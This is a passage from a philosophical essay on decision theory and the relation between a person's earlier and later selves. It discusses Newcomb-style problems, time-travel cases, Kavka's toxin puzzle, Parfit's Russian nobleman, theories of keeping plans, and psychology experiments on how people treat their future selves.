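Carlsmith extends the argument to the past. Suppose the copying happened on Monday and you choose on Friday. Your state on Monday, together with the program and Friday's inputs, already fixed what you would do. If you cooperate on Friday, it will always have been true that someone in that state would go on to cooperate. To check, you could run a copy of your Monday state that had been locked away all week and watch it do the same. Carlsmith thinks you can settle a fact about Monday in the same sense that you can settle the future in a deterministic world, where the future is equally fixed. He doesn't think this changes Monday, just as Lewis's time traveller doesn't change 1921.

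One reader objected that it would be truer to say that the past controls you. Carlsmith replied that he isn't attached to the word "control" and cares more about showing that causal theory is wrong. Defenders of causal theory also have to explain what would have been different if a deterministic agent had chosen otherwise. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes two intuitions about this, that no law of nature would have been broken and that the universe would have started the same way. They seem incompatible, and many people think causal theorists are in trouble whichever one they give up.

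Even if Carlsmith is right, Friday's choice settles only a narrow fact about Monday, namely what you were then going to do on Friday. It has no bearing on whether you had a pleasant Monday unless something that day depended on your later choice. For example, suppose the translator's aunt, an excellent judge of character, bought her a desk in January if and only if she expected the translator to finish the novel. Finishing it in June would be good evidence that the translator had a desk in January, except that by June she can already see whether she has one.

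### How much alike are earlier and later selves?

The translator has the same education and many of the same habits in June as in January. But Carlsmith's copies match because they have identical inputs, and a person never has identical inputs at two different dates. In June the translator knows how dull the later chapters are, may be in a worse mood, and may no longer want a finished book.

Carlsmith thinks his argument survives some differences, such as small copying errors or hats of different colours, as long as the choices remain strongly correlated. In a 2015 article listed on PhilPapers' *causal decision theory* page, Arif Ahmed similarly argues that it is irrational to treat an infallible predictor differently from a fallible one. But Carlsmith admits that the case is most compelling when you can do anything at all, for any reason, and the copy still does the same. Even a slight psychological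 difference would soon lead you and the copy to do different things when you were only playing around, and the translator certainly can't decide what she doodled in January by doodling it now.

In this invented case, a person's own past choice takes the place of the twin's. Every December, an employer lets staff put aside $100, triples it, and pays out the $300 a year later. A woman who cares only about the money she gets this December can't remember whether she took part last year, and she hasn't opened her statement.

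| | She took part last year | She didn't take part last year |
|---|---|---|
| **She puts $100 aside now** | $200 | −$100 |
| **She keeps the $100** | $300 | $0 |

On causal theory, she should keep the $100. On evidential theory, she should put it aside if the probability that she chooses alike in both years is more than two thirds. Lewis's formula gives this threshold when the smaller sum is a third of the larger. A past self only slightly better than a coin toss as a guide would be reliable enough in Newcomb's problem, but not here.

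Once she opens the statement, the two theories agree. If $300 is on its way, she will get it whatever she does now, and she is $100 better off this month if she keeps her money. In the same way, we usually know what our past selves did. The translator remembers whether she gave up her evenings in January, so working hard in June can't give her better news about those evenings.

Even someone who has forgotten may learn very little from her choice. Carlsmith discusses a well-known objection to evidential theory, in which a lesion causes both a fatal illness and a tendency to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Evidential theorists seem committed to giving up the pleasure of smoking for good news about a lesion they already either have or don't have. They can reply with the tickle defence. If the lesion works by making people want to smoke, anyone who notices the craving already has the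 bad news, and refusing a cigarette won't improve it. Carlsmith is unsure whether this works for people who don't know their own motives. But the woman with the unopened statement can probably tell whether she is in a thrifty mood. If so, she already has most of the evidence about last year that her choice could give her.

A case by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gives Carlsmith more serious doubts about evidential theory. A reliable predictor writes to you and demands $1,000. She says she sends the letter only if exactly one of two things is true: you will pay when you get it, or your house has termites, which would cost you $1 million. People who get the letter and pay therefore have no termites, so evidential theory tells you to pay. But a habit of paying doesn't keep termites out, and only means that you receive more of these letters.

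Carlsmith also wonders whether someone who reads about a First World War prison camp, and hopes the guards were kind, has a slight reason to be kinder now, because one person's kindness is weak evidence of another's. Many people would find it absurd to act for this reason even if the evidence were stronger, because doing so is an attempt to improve the past. A person's choices are much stronger evidence about their own past self, but the same objection applies.

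If the woman puts $100 aside, she does it for the $300 she hopes is coming. Last year's self has already kept her money or given it up, and gets nothing either way. So evidential theory can give a person a selfish reason to act as if she were cooperating with a past self, without giving her any reason to treat that self fairly or repay it.

### Being your own predictor

Ainslie thinks that Newcomb's problem attracts people to the single box because it resembles the everyday problem of self-control, in which each of us is our own predictor. He reverses the boxes in one sentence of his explanation, but the rest of it makes sense only in this order:

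| | Newcomb's problem | Self-control |
|---|---|---|
| **Transparent box** | $1,000 | The pleasure of giving in this once |
| **Opaque box** | $1 million or nothing | What you can now expect to gain from resisting over the long run |
| **Predictor** | A stranger who is usually right | You, judging by your own record |

A person who knows she usually resists can look forward to the rewards of resisting, so her opaque box is full. If she knows she usually gives in, the box is empty, and resisting today seems pointless.

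The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky found that students tended to prefer the single box, and attributed this to magical thinking. Ainslie thinks the students were applying a sensible lesson from ordinary life, where a choice, such as one of the smoker's lapses, can both indicate and affect what you will do later.

This may well explain why the single box is tempting, but it doesn't justify taking it. For Lewis, the problem requires that you can't affect whether you get the million. In Ainslie's version you can, because giving in reduces what you can look forward to. A causal theorist can therefore take both of Newcomb's boxes and still refuse a second helping of dessert. The abstract of *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* draws a similar distinction using game theory: you should take one box if the problem will recur indefinitely, and both if you face it once.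 Ainslie agrees that a strategy that is realistic in a repeated game may not be in a single one. He adds that we seldom meet single games, so we instinctively follow the strategy for repeated ones.

The smoker with the pill does face the single version. On causal theory, she should smoke if she would enjoy the cigarette enough, since she can't affect tomorrow. On evidential theory, she should not smoke if smoking tonight would be strong enough evidence that she will keep smoking, unless her craving already gives her the same evidence.

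Ainslie also discusses believers in predestination, who think that God has already decided whom to save. They can't earn salvation by good works, but good works may be a sign that they have it. Some psychologists regard doing good for the sake of this sign as self-deception. Ainslie replies that a good deed may be valid evidence whatever the motive, and that the ability to keep expecting salvation might itself be the mark of the saved. In this case the important decision really does lie in the past, but much of what the believers gain still comes from ordinary causes, because doing good keeps up their confidence, which makes it easier to go on doing good.

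### Arranging the evidence

A time machine could give people evidence about future events, and they might be able to influence how that evidence came about. Nikk Effingham discusses such cases in *Time Travel: Probability and Impossibility* (2020), and Bourne and Caddick Bourne examine his arguments in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice* (2024).

In one case, Effingham's future self appears, dying of radiation sickness, and says that a nuclear war will kill everyone. Nobody can change the past or the future, so war seems inevitable. But you could torture or hypnotise the younger Effingham until he believed that a war had taken place, poison him with polonium, and send him back to give his warning. Then everything you saw would be consistent with no war happening. Effingham thinks this would be rational. In another case, you are at an archaeological dig where you may keep whatever you find,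 and you badly want a certain statue. You read in tomorrow's newspaper that a person with one thumb will find it. Everyone at the dig seems to have two thumbs, and you have a pair of hedge clippers. Effingham thinks that if you value the statue more than your thumb, you should cut the thumb off.

A causal theorist would normally object that losing a thumb doesn't lead you to a statue, just as taking one box doesn't put a million dollars in it. Effingham argues that in time-travel cases, choices like these do make the kind of difference causal theorists care about. He imagines a company offering you odds of ten million to one that a healthy, determined time traveller will kill his own grandfather in 1930. You would be mad to bet on it, because you know that something will stop him. So when we ask what would happen if he tried, we should hold fixed that his grandfather survives. More generally,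 Effingham says, we should treat any possible course of events, however unlikely, as closer to the truth than an impossible one.

Effingham then imagines that you can trick an enemy into trying to use a time machine. He has argued that you should be effectively certain that such a journey won't succeed. The only thing that could prevent this one is an extremely unlikely event that would infect your enemy with a deadly virus. So the event will happen if you trick him, and almost certainly won't if you don't. No physical process links the trick to the virus, but Effingham thinks that this dependence either is causation or can stand in for it. If he is right, causal theorists have causal reasons to choose as evidential theorists do.

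In *Time Travel*, her review of Effingham's book, Miller (2021) reports an argument against travelling back in time. Few time travellers are around, so if everyone had a time machine, something would have to stop nearly all of them from coming here. A single catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, is more likely than a long series of separate accidents. Effingham therefore advises us not to travel back in time, even if we learn how, so as not to bring the catastrophe about.

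Bourne and Caddick Bourne reply that at best Effingham has shown that impossibility matters to causal theorists, not that time travel does. In the statue case, you could cut off your thumb and another one-thumbed person could find the statue. To rule this out, you would have to hold fixed that a one-thumbed person finds it and that everyone else at the dig has two thumbs, which amounts to holding fixed that you find it. If you had read in the newspaper that you find it, you would have little reason to cut off your thumb. You could keep digging and regret the accident in which you were going to lose the thumb.

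The war is a better case for Effingham, since you would at least be causing the visitor's illness and false belief. A causal theorist can still say that this does nothing to prevent a war. If someone is going to launch the missiles, they will do so whatever you do to Effingham.

Bourne and Caddick Bourne don't think either side in these disputes is irrational. They compare a person who rejects superstition, walks under a ladder, then falls over and loses her keys down a drain. She looks ridiculous, but she made no mistake. In Newcomb's problem, someone who takes both boxes looks foolish for missing out on a million, and someone who takes one looks foolish for turning down free money. Each is right by one standard and wrong by the other, so Bourne and Caddick Bourne conclude that such cases can't show which theory is correct. This explains why the argument has gone on for so long, but it doesn't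 help anyone decide whether to use the clippers.

In a 1982 letter, Lewis admitted that news from the future puzzled him too. A knight could buy armour that would greatly improve his chance of surviving tomorrow's battle, but it would cost him everything he has. He then learns from a reliable source that he will survive, though not whether he will have bought the armour. Effingham thinks the knight should keep his money. Lewis had "no idea", because he saw excellent reasons on both sides. The knight knows less than the smoker in Monterosso's problem, who learned what would happen whether or not she smoked, because he may survive only if he buys the armour.

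### What is left to decide

The knight can still decide about the armour because he doesn't know whether he bought it. If he knew, it would be odd for him to keep deliberating. Some philosophers hold that it is unreasonable to deliberate about doing something when we are already certain whether we will, unless the certainty comes from our own decision. Carl Ginet argued in 1962 that by deciding we go from not knowing what we will do to knowing it, so someone who already knows has nothing left to decide. The same holds if we are not absolutely certain but treat the matter as settled, as you do when you assume that your house will still be there this evening.

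This rarely stops us from deliberating, because we have records of the past and none of the future. The translator can look at photographs of last January, but she can only guess about next January from her plans and her character. A time traveller may carry records of what lies ahead of him. Tim has every reason to be certain that his grandfather lived until 1957. If he believes his evidence, he can't reasonably deliberate about whether to kill him in 1921. He can still deliberate about whether to pull the trigger, or whether his grandfather deserves to die.

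Tim could avoid the restriction by taking a pill to forget what he knows, or by doubting that the past is fixed. But then he could deliberate only because he had lost or ignored good evidence, and the doubt would be harder to keep up after several failed attempts. The restriction also weakens the case for Effingham's catastrophe. That argument assumes that people would keep trying to do things they know won't happen, but reasonable travellers wouldn't.

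Lewis and Vihvelin disagree about whether Tim is able to kill his grandfather. The restriction doesn't settle that, since people may be able to do things that they shouldn't deliberate about. But it suggests that when someone in Tim's position works out his options for a decision, he should hold fixed whatever his evidence settles independently of that decision, including his grandfather's survival.

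The same restriction applies to the sixty-year-old who goes back to bargain with her thirty-year-old self over 100 units of savings. Suppose the past is fixed, and she remembers from her youth that the talks ended with 70 units for the younger self and 30 for the older. She can't reasonably deliberate about whether to hold out for 40, and she can't seriously threaten to burn the money if the talks fail, because she knows how they end. Only the younger self, who doesn't know the outcome, can still weigh that threat and decide what to offer. If the older woman announces the terms she remembers and her younger self believes her, neither has anything left to decide. The younger self may doubt her, though, since the visitor would have an obvious motive to lie about the terms.

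People who never travel in time are in a similar position towards any past self whose choices they remember. In January, the translator didn't know whether she would finish the novel, so she had to guess when deciding how many evenings to give up for it. By June, she knows whether she gave them up, so she can't offer to finish the novel in return for them and can decide only what to do now.

Some philosophers would let her reason as if she didn't know. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and you can see the million. On both causal and evidential decision theory, you should take both boxes. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, argues that you should instead follow the plan that would have been best at the beginning, before the predictor decided, which means leaving the $1,000. Carlsmith is sympathetic to views of this kind, although they require people to turn down money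 they can see. If the translator accepted Greene's view, she might have a reason to finish the novel that didn't depend on a debt to her January self or on anything she could learn about that self. But Carlsmith doesn't know which point of view to judge a plan from. January is one candidate, but so is early childhood, and few adults would want to be bound by what seemed best to them then.

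## The conference, the toxin and the nobleman: carrying out an earlier plan

If Greene is right, the translator may have a reason to finish the novel in June simply because finishing it was the best plan in January. Many people hope for such a reason when they make a plan they expect to dislike later.

In the essay that retells Hume's story of the two farmers, Thoma describes someone deciding whether to go to a conference in a beautiful city. It would help his work, and good friends will be there, but he has deadlines to meet and has recently decided to spend less and live more healthily. He concludes that he should go, and work in the evenings. If he couldn't rely on himself to do that, he would rather not go. He suspects that once he is on the beach with a cocktail, and friends are urging him on, he will change his mind about what is best.

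| | At home, deciding | In the city, tempted |
|---|---|---|
| **Best** | Go and work in the evenings | Go and enjoy the city |
| **Second** | Stay at home | Go and work in the evenings |
| **Worst** | Go and enjoy the city | Stay at home |

If he expects to give in, he has to choose between staying at home and enjoying the city, so he stays at home. Yet both before the trip and when tempted, he would rather go and work in the evenings than stay at home. Some writers have therefore suggested that he make a deal with himself: the earlier self agrees to go, and the later self agrees to work.

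Thoma grants that farmers have reason to keep such deals, but she doubts that the traveller does. If his later self is a separate person, that self never agreed to the plan, and if they are the same person, he is usually free to change his mind. The same argument came up when an older self travelled back to bargain. For example, Thoma used to dislike driving, but she now likes it and has dropped any plans she had to avoid it.

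The later self benefited from the trip, but he doesn't owe anything for it, because the earlier self gave up nothing for his sake. The earlier self went because he expected to get the result he liked best, which on Pettigrew's definition makes the trip an investment and not a sacrifice.

In *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, Thoma also considers an argument of Gauthier's that doesn't need a deal. Gauthier thinks we should judge whole ways of making decisions by how well they serve us, and follow the best one even when it recommends an act we don't currently prefer. His rule is to keep a resolution if doing so will leave you better off than you would have been without it. Without a resolution, the traveller would have stayed at home, which his tempted self ranks last, so by Gauthier's rule he should work.

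Thoma replies that this rule isn't the best one by the tempted self's standards, because the tempted traveller would prefer a rule that let him plan to enjoy the city and then do so. Gauthier later pointed out that tempted people usually still want to resist similar temptations in future, and argued that they should act on that standing preference. But in the traveller's view, a rule that made an exception for tonight would be better still.

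Thoma suggests that we stop assuming that people's preferences at the moment of choice settle what it is rational for them to do. Perhaps the traveller never stopped caring about his deadlines and his health, and the beach has only confused him about what he wants. Then he should work because that is what he most wants, and he doesn't need a deal. If what he cares about has changed, the arguments for resisting still fail. We also can't assume that the temporary preference is always the confused one. Thoma cites Chrisoula Andreou's example of a woman who has resolved to give birth without an epidural and asks for one during labour. Her request may express what she cares about better than her resolution did.

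### Why you can't intend to drink the toxin

The traveller has trouble with his plan because his preferences change, but a plan can also fail when the planner's preferences stay the same. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines that an eccentric billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether you have the intention. If you do, you will have the money by ten in the morning, hours before you are due to drink, and you are then free to change your mind.

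You can't collect the million by planning to form the intention and then leave the toxin alone, because if that is your plan, you don't intend to drink. You might then decide that a million dollars is worth a day's illness and that you will drink. By the afternoon, though, you will either have the money or not, and drinking won't affect that. You will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. You can see this tonight, so you expect not to drink, and you can't intend to do something you expect to decide against.

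The contract forbids you to create another reason to drink. You can't arrange for a hitman to kill you, or for your fortune to go to a political party you dislike, if you don't drink. You also can't have a hypnotist implant the intention.

Kavka thinks intentions are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for the act itself. On his view, you can't intend to drink the toxin, because you have good reason to form the intention but no reason to drink. If an intention were a command we give ourselves, you would only have to watch the clock and give the command at midnight. Similarly, you couldn't believe it was raining while looking at a dry street, however much somebody offered you.

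Dividing you into selves doesn't help much here, because you want the same things at midnight and in the afternoon. At both times you would most like the million without the illness, and would rather have both than neither. Between those times, you learn whether you have the money, like the person in the last section who can see what is in both boxes. Greene thinks that person should leave the $1,000, and by the same reasoning you should presumably drink the toxin.

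### The actor's stake

Ainslie removes the brain scanner from the story by asking you to imagine that you are a mediocre film actor with a big break. Your character has to go down a frightening toboggan run. A stuntman can do the run, but you must first play a scene in which you are terrified. You can't fake the fear, and the director will fire you if you aren't convincing. The run really does terrify you, so you could sign up to do it yourself, then back out after the scene and let the stuntman take your place. But if you know beforehand that you can back out, you may not be frightened enough to play the scene.

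When Ainslie puts this to audiences, someone occasionally says that if the director wanted to shoot the scene again, an actor who had backed out once would find it hard to believe in the intention a second time. Ainslie thinks this is part of the answer, but asks what happens if the actor knows there will be no second take.

His solution is that you stake the credibility of your future resolutions. If you back out, you will find it harder to believe yourself the next time you resolve to do something frightening. That gives you a reason to go down the run even after the scene is over, so you can intend to do it. The stake has to be worth more to you than avoiding the run. If it covered only toboggan runs, it would be worth almost nothing, because you may never see another, so you would probably have to include your resolutions to face fears in general.

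This avoids the puzzle by giving you the reason to drink the toxin that Kavka said you lacked. Kavka remarks that promising yourself to drink could work if you were one of those "strange people" who take pride in never releasing themselves from such promises. On Ainslie's theory, most of us are a little like them, because we need to be able to trust ourselves.

The idea that backing out weakens your trust in yourself works better for the toboggan run than for the toxin. Most people will have to face other fears, and someone who backs out of the run has given in to one. Someone who doesn't drink the toxin after receiving the money has only avoided a pointless illness. If she later resolves to give up smoking, it is hard to see why she should trust herself less. Ainslie allows that you might regard the run as a special case, though he adds that a later self might not. The toxin is a much more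 special case, so too little self-trust may be at stake. Someone who expected never to face another frightening task would also have little at stake in the run.

Ainslie says that once he has explained his solution, audiences soon accept it and stop struggling with the puzzle. He counts this in its favour, but people may welcome any tidy answer to a puzzle that has been annoying them.

### A promise to a husband who has changed

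The traveller's earlier and later selves are perhaps weeks apart and the actor's only hours, but Parfit (1984) describes a man whose selves are decades apart. In *Reasons and Persons*, a young Russian nobleman will inherit vast estates in several years. As a socialist, he means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically, and that nobody can revoke without his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He says that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age, having lost his ideals, he asks her to revoke the document and tells her that he releases her from her promise.

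Most of us believe that people of sound mind can always release others from promises made to them, and Parfit agrees that no form of words can prevent this. If a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order to the contrary, and then tells them to retreat, they should retreat. If you make a friend promise never to give you cigarettes, the friend may refuse when you beg for one, but only because addiction impairs your judgement. The nobleman's judgement is not impaired. So if his wife is right to think that he can't release her, it must be because she made the promise to somebody else. Parfit thinks she can reasonably see it this way. On this view, the young man she loved is gone, and her promise to him is like a promise to a friend, now dead, to help his children. Nobody can release her from it.

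Parfit also says that people may be unable to commit their later selves, because a person can arguably bind only himself or herself. Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, uses this principle against him. If the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man has no right to give away the older man's land. The young man could give away land that he would own while still a socialist, but then nobody would ask to revoke the gift. The nobleman's position is therefore like the traveller's. If there are two selves, the earlier one can't commit the later one, and if there is one man, he has changed his mind and can release his wife from her promise.

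Beck adds that the wife will have changed too. Parfit thinks that the connections between earlier and later parts of a life weaken considerably over twenty years, so she may no longer be the self who promised. If the change in her husband is like a death, she is also his widow rather than the wife whose consent the document requires. If the connections have only weakened, she may still be partly bound by her promise, and he may still be able to partly release her from it. Beck says it is "anybody's guess" whether the partial promise and the partial release cancel each other out.

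Parfit could answer some of this by saying that he compares the change to a death only in certain ways. The wife might think of the young man as gone for questions of loyalty but not of marriage. Parfit would still have to explain why the land should be treated like the loyalty rather than the marriage.

We may also sympathize with the wife largely because her refusal helps the peasants. Suppose the young man had been a conservative who feared becoming a socialist, and had signed a document to stop himself from ever giving the land away. In middle age he sees how the peasants live and asks his wife to let him give it to them. Few people would want her to refuse out of loyalty to the young man she married, though his claim on her is the same as in the original case.

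Even if the earlier decision doesn't automatically stand, people manage their later selves in ways that would be wrong with anyone else. In *Are prudential reasons just moral reasons?*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Graham Curtiss-Rowlands imagines that a doctor has warned you of serious but not life-threatening illness unless you exercise more. You may sign yourself up for a tedious gym class that starts in six weeks and is very hard to leave, but if your partner signed you up without asking, you could reasonably object. He concludes that prudence gives us reasons to be paternalistic towards our future selves that morality rarely gives us towards other adults, so prudence can't just be morality applied to our later selves.

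A reader objected that the cases look alike once we include consent, because your partner could sign you up if you agreed, and you agree when you sign yourself up. Curtiss-Rowlands replied that present consent counts for less as the future self becomes more distant and more like another person. He thinks the young nobleman's consent doesn't justify what he does to the older man.

The gym class is for the later self's own good, but the nobleman's document takes the later self's land for the good of the peasants. Permission to be paternalistic towards yourself doesn't cover that. If the older man is a different self, the younger one is doing to him what he could not do to a stranger. If they are the same man, he is giving away a fortune that he expects to own, as people sometimes do and later regret. The gift may then be proper, but he can still release his wife from her promise. The document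 could then be revoked only with her consent, and she would have to decide for herself whether to give it. She might refuse because the peasants are counting on the land, even if she owes nothing to a husband who no longer exists.

### Reasons to keep a plan

The nobleman's document is an example of binding oneself in advance, which works by changing what a later self can do or the consequences of doing it. The traveller could leave his credit card at home, or bet a colleague a large sum that he will work every evening. These methods don't require him to care about his earlier plan when the time comes, but they can have drawbacks. Staying at home is in effect one such method, since it keeps him from going to the beach, but it also makes him miss the conference.

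McClennen's resolute choice uses no outside help. A resolute person chooses the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out, provided that at every stage she prefers the result to what she would have got by always acting on her preferences at the time. The traveller meets this condition because both of his rankings put working in the evenings above staying at home. You meet it in the toxin case too, since a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. A resolute person would therefore drink the toxin with the money already in the bank, which many people find hard to accept.

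Bratman wants to explain why the traveller should keep his plan without concluding that you should drink the toxin. According to Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, Bratman thinks resolute choice leaves people too little room to act on a new view of their options. He also rejects sophisticated choice, in which you predict what you will want later and make the best of it, because it can't explain why we should sometimes keep a plan that now looks second best. He proposes a test based on regret. Roughly, you should keep a plan if, when it is over, you will be glad you kept it and would have been sorry if you hadn't. When the traveller gets home, he will be glad to have worked. Drinking the toxin fails the test because you will wish you hadn't. The nobleman's plan also fails if he stays a conservative for the rest of his life.

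Someone who is tempted may not care now about what he will regret later. Gold (2021), in *Guard against temptation*, summarises the answer in Bratman's more recent work. People who make plans usually want to govern their own lives over time, not just from one moment to the next. If the traveller has this aim, his wish to go to the beach conflicts with something else he cares about, and the thought of regret may lead him to keep to his plan. Bratman claims that people who plan have good reasons to have this aim, not that rationality requires everyone to have it. Sergio Tenenbaum, in *On self-governance over time* (2021), accepts that governing oneself at a single time can support principles of rationality, but doubts that governing oneself over time can do the same.

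The philosopher Richard Holton holds that the point of a resolution is to withstand wishes we know we will have later, and that it can be rational not to reconsider it. Gold objects that this doesn't help someone who has already begun to reconsider. She also finds it strange that people should stay motivated in this way, because if you have resolved to eat only one biscuit and someone offers you another, remembering the resolution is a sign that you have probably come to want the second one.

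### Jo's examination

In *Team Reasoning, Framing and Self-Control*, Natalie Gold (2013) starts from the usual model in decision theory, where each self asks, "What should I-now do?" She thinks a self can also ask what the person over time should do. This idea comes from Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden's work on team reasoning, in which people ask "What should we do?", find the combination of actions that is best for the team, and then do their part. In the earlier table of payoffs, Hume's farmers get 6 between them if both help and at most 4 otherwise, so as a team they should help each other.

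Gold's *Putting Willpower into Decision Theory* gives the example of Jo, who has an exam on the third day and can study or rest on each of the first two. Her payoff is −3 for a day of studying and 0 for a day of rest. She passes only if she studies on both days, and passing gives her a payoff of 10 on the third day. Each cell lists the payoffs to her selves on the three days, followed by the total.

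| | Jo studies on day 2 | Jo rests on day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Jo studies on day 1** | −3, −3, 10 (total 4) | −3, 0, 0 (total −3) |
| **Jo rests on day 1** | 0, −3, 0 (total −3) | 0, 0, 0 (total 0) |

Suppose each self cares only about its own day. Resting gives it 0 and studying gives it −3, whatever the other self does. Jo therefore rests on both days and fails.

Suppose that on the second day Jo remembers having studied and asks what is best for her as a whole. Studying again brings the total to 4 and resting leaves it at −3, so she studies. On the first day she has to guess whether she will think like this tomorrow. If the probability is *p*, studying today is worth 4*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 7*p* − 3 on average, and resting is worth 0. She should study only if *p* is more than 3/7, or about 43 per cent, because one day of studying is worse than none. This fits the way people hesitate to begin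 a diet they don't expect to keep.

Gold makes the examination pass-fail so that the benefit of studying today depends on whether Jo also studies tomorrow. If each day of study took 3 from Jo's total and added 5 to it regardless of the other days, she would get the highest total by studying today, whatever she expected to do tomorrow, and team reasoning would add nothing. Gold thinks people often see temptations as having a threshold. A dieter who wants to fit into a particular dress, for example, gains nothing from refusing one dessert unless she refuses enough of the others.

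But the threshold also makes temptation weaker. Suppose each self cares about all three days but counts its own day double. If Jo has studied on the first day, her second self would lose 6 and gain 10 by studying, so it studies. Her first self can foresee this. By studying, it would lose 6 for its own day and 3 for the next, and gain the same 10, so it also studies. Jo passes without any team reasoning. Temptation can stop her only if each self counts its own day more than about 2.3 times as much as the others. In the version where each day earns 5 by itself, counting it double is enough to make her rest, since the loss of 6 outweighs the gain.

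A self who wanted the highest total for Jo would also get the same answers as one who reasons as part of a team. Gold would reply that a self can care about the other selves without regarding the whole person as the one who acts. She illustrates this with someone crossing a two-lane street. On the usual model, the first self walks to the middle because it predicts that the next self will want to continue to the far side. The person gets across, but neither self can think of itself as crossing the street.

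On Gold's account, an earlier self can act like a football coach who works out a plan and tells the players their parts. A later self who identifies with the whole person can then remember the plan and follow it without working everything out again. Remembering the plan may also encourage the later self to identify with the person, but if the later self doesn't, the plan has no authority over it.

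### Two levels, and which accounts need selves

In her 2021 paper, Gold treats Thoma's argument about the traveller as a problem that her own account has to answer. She has to explain why the later self should follow a plan it never agreed to, if the selves are separate, or why its new preferences don't replace the old ones, if they are the same agent.

She replies that the argument confuses the relation between a person's selves with the relation between each self and the whole person. The selves can be separate from one another and still be parts of one person. She compares them to successive governments of a country. A law that one government passes stays in force until another repeals it, and each government is supposed to act for the whole nation. When the traveller reaches the beach, his new preferences do replace the old ones as far as his present self is concerned, but what is best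 for him as a whole hasn't changed. If his present self identifies with the whole person, he has a reason to work that doesn't depend on having agreed to anything.

This is a good answer to the complaint that the later self never consented, since nobody has to consent to being part of a person. But it doesn't explain why he should identify with the whole person and not with his present self. Gold accepts that instrumental rationality can't settle this, because his aims depend on which of the two he identifies with. If the reason were only that more people or selves would benefit, he might have to identify with all of humanity. She suggests that the reason may be our need to unify our lives around long projects, an idea she takes from Christine Korsgaard, or Bratman's aim of self-government.

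Thoma could say that this makes the team unnecessary. If the traveller really cares about the interests of the whole person, he should work for that reason alone, and if he doesn't, telling him that he belongs to a team won't move him. Thoma and Gold disagree partly over whether there is a fact about what he cares about before he takes up either point of view. Thoma's suggestion assumes that there may be, while Gold denies that instrumental reasoning can begin until the traveller has taken one up.

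Gold's reply also works only for temporary changes. The traveller will probably go back to his old view when he gets home, so it is plausible that the whole person never changed his mind. Blandine and the nobleman, as far as anyone can tell, have changed their values permanently. Gold treats such cases as a separate question, and warns that tempted people may persuade themselves that their own change is permanent.

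The accounts differ over the toxin and over how much they need a person to be several selves.

| Account | Would it have you drink the toxin? | Does it need separate selves? |
|---|---|---|
| **A deal between selves** | Only if the later self has agreed to it | Yes |
| **Binding yourself in advance** | Yes, but the contract forbids it | No |
| **Staking your credibility** | If the stake is large enough | No |
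| **Resolute choice** | Yes | Only if the reason is that the selves benefit one another |
| **Avoiding regret** | No | No |
| **Team reasoning** | Apparently not | Yes, as parts of one person |

Team reasoning seems to give no reason to drink because, once the money is in the bank, the illness is as bad for the whole person as for the self who has to drink. Gold also says that she uses selves to model choices and is not committed to the view that people are really made up of temporal parts.

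Bratman goes furthest in the other direction, arguing in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* that individuals' ability to plan their own activities over time, with certain further elements, is enough to explain how small groups act together. If he is right, one person's plan carried out over several months is more basic than cooperation between people. It would then be circular to explain how the translator sticks to her plan by saying that her selves cooperate, at least if they cooperate in the way Bratman describes.

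## Experiments in which people meet a simulated future self

Bratman and Gold disagree about how to understand one person acting over time. Psychologists have tested whether people treat their future selves like other people, and whether meeting a simulated one changes what they choose.

Pronin, Olivola and Kennedy (2008) asked people how much of a disgusting liquid they would commit to drinking for the sake of science. According to the magazine Nautilus, it was a mixture of ketchup and soy sauce, and students who had to drink it that day agreed to two tablespoons. Students deciding how much they would drink the following semester, or how much other students would drink, chose about half a cup on average, four times as much. In three more experiments, about tutoring in exam week, receiving e-mails for charity and waiting for a larger lottery prize, people's decisions for their future selves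 also resembled their decisions for others and differed from their decisions for their present selves.

Pronin and colleagues think this happens at least partly because inner experience especially influences decisions about the present self. A student can almost taste the drink she is about to swallow, but not next semester's drink or somebody else's. If that is the reason, she could agree to drink the half cup next semester without thinking of her future self as another person.

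People may also do less for a future self they can't picture. The Templeton Foundation describes preliminary studies in which Burum and Gilbert let people leave unpleasant work for later. Those who expected a disgusting drink and those who expected a delicious one left equal amounts of work. Those who didn't know which drink to expect left more.

### Is a future self like a neighbour?

The economist Julian Jamison and the neuroscientist Jon Wegener make a much stronger claim in *Multiple Selves in Intertemporal Choice* (2009). They propose that people actually regard their future selves as separate persons, and that choices over time are strategic interactions between several agents. Economists often model saving over a lifetime as a game between selves who each make one decision, but they usually mean only that people behave as if this were so.

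Games between a person's present and future selves usually have more than one equilibrium, meaning a pattern of choices that no self would gain by departing from alone. In a good equilibrium, every self refuses a cigarette because each expects a single lapse to make all the later selves lapse too, which is close to Ainslie's account of precedents. In a bad one, they all smoke. Jamison and Wegener claim that people predict and empathise with their future selves using the same brain system they use for other people.

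They cite five brain-imaging studies in which people imagined themselves in future situations. These tasks consistently activated the temporal poles and the temporoparietal junction, regions that are also active when people work out what others think. In their own study with colleagues, 16 people chose between money now and money in a week, a month or a year. Activity around the temporoparietal junction fell as the delay grew, and it fell most in the people who demanded the most money to wait (a correlation of 0.74).

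Jamison and Wegener admit that this region does other things too, so its activity doesn't prove that people were thinking about a mind. One of the reviews they cite found a common network for imagining the future, understanding other people, remembering one's own life and finding one's way around, perhaps because all of these require people to picture a situation they are not in. They also warn that behaviour alone can't settle the matter, since people could make similar choices for others and for their future selves through entirely separate processes. The same warning applies to the half-cup result in the ketchup and soy sauce experiment.

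Nautilus reports on another brain study, in which the psychologist Hal Hershfield and his colleagues looked at two regions that are more active when people think about themselves than about someone else. These regions were also more active when people thought about their present selves than their future selves. Activity was similar when people described themselves in ten years and when they described Matt Damon or Natalie Portman. The people with the biggest difference in activity between present and future self were the least likely to prefer large later sums to small immediate ones.

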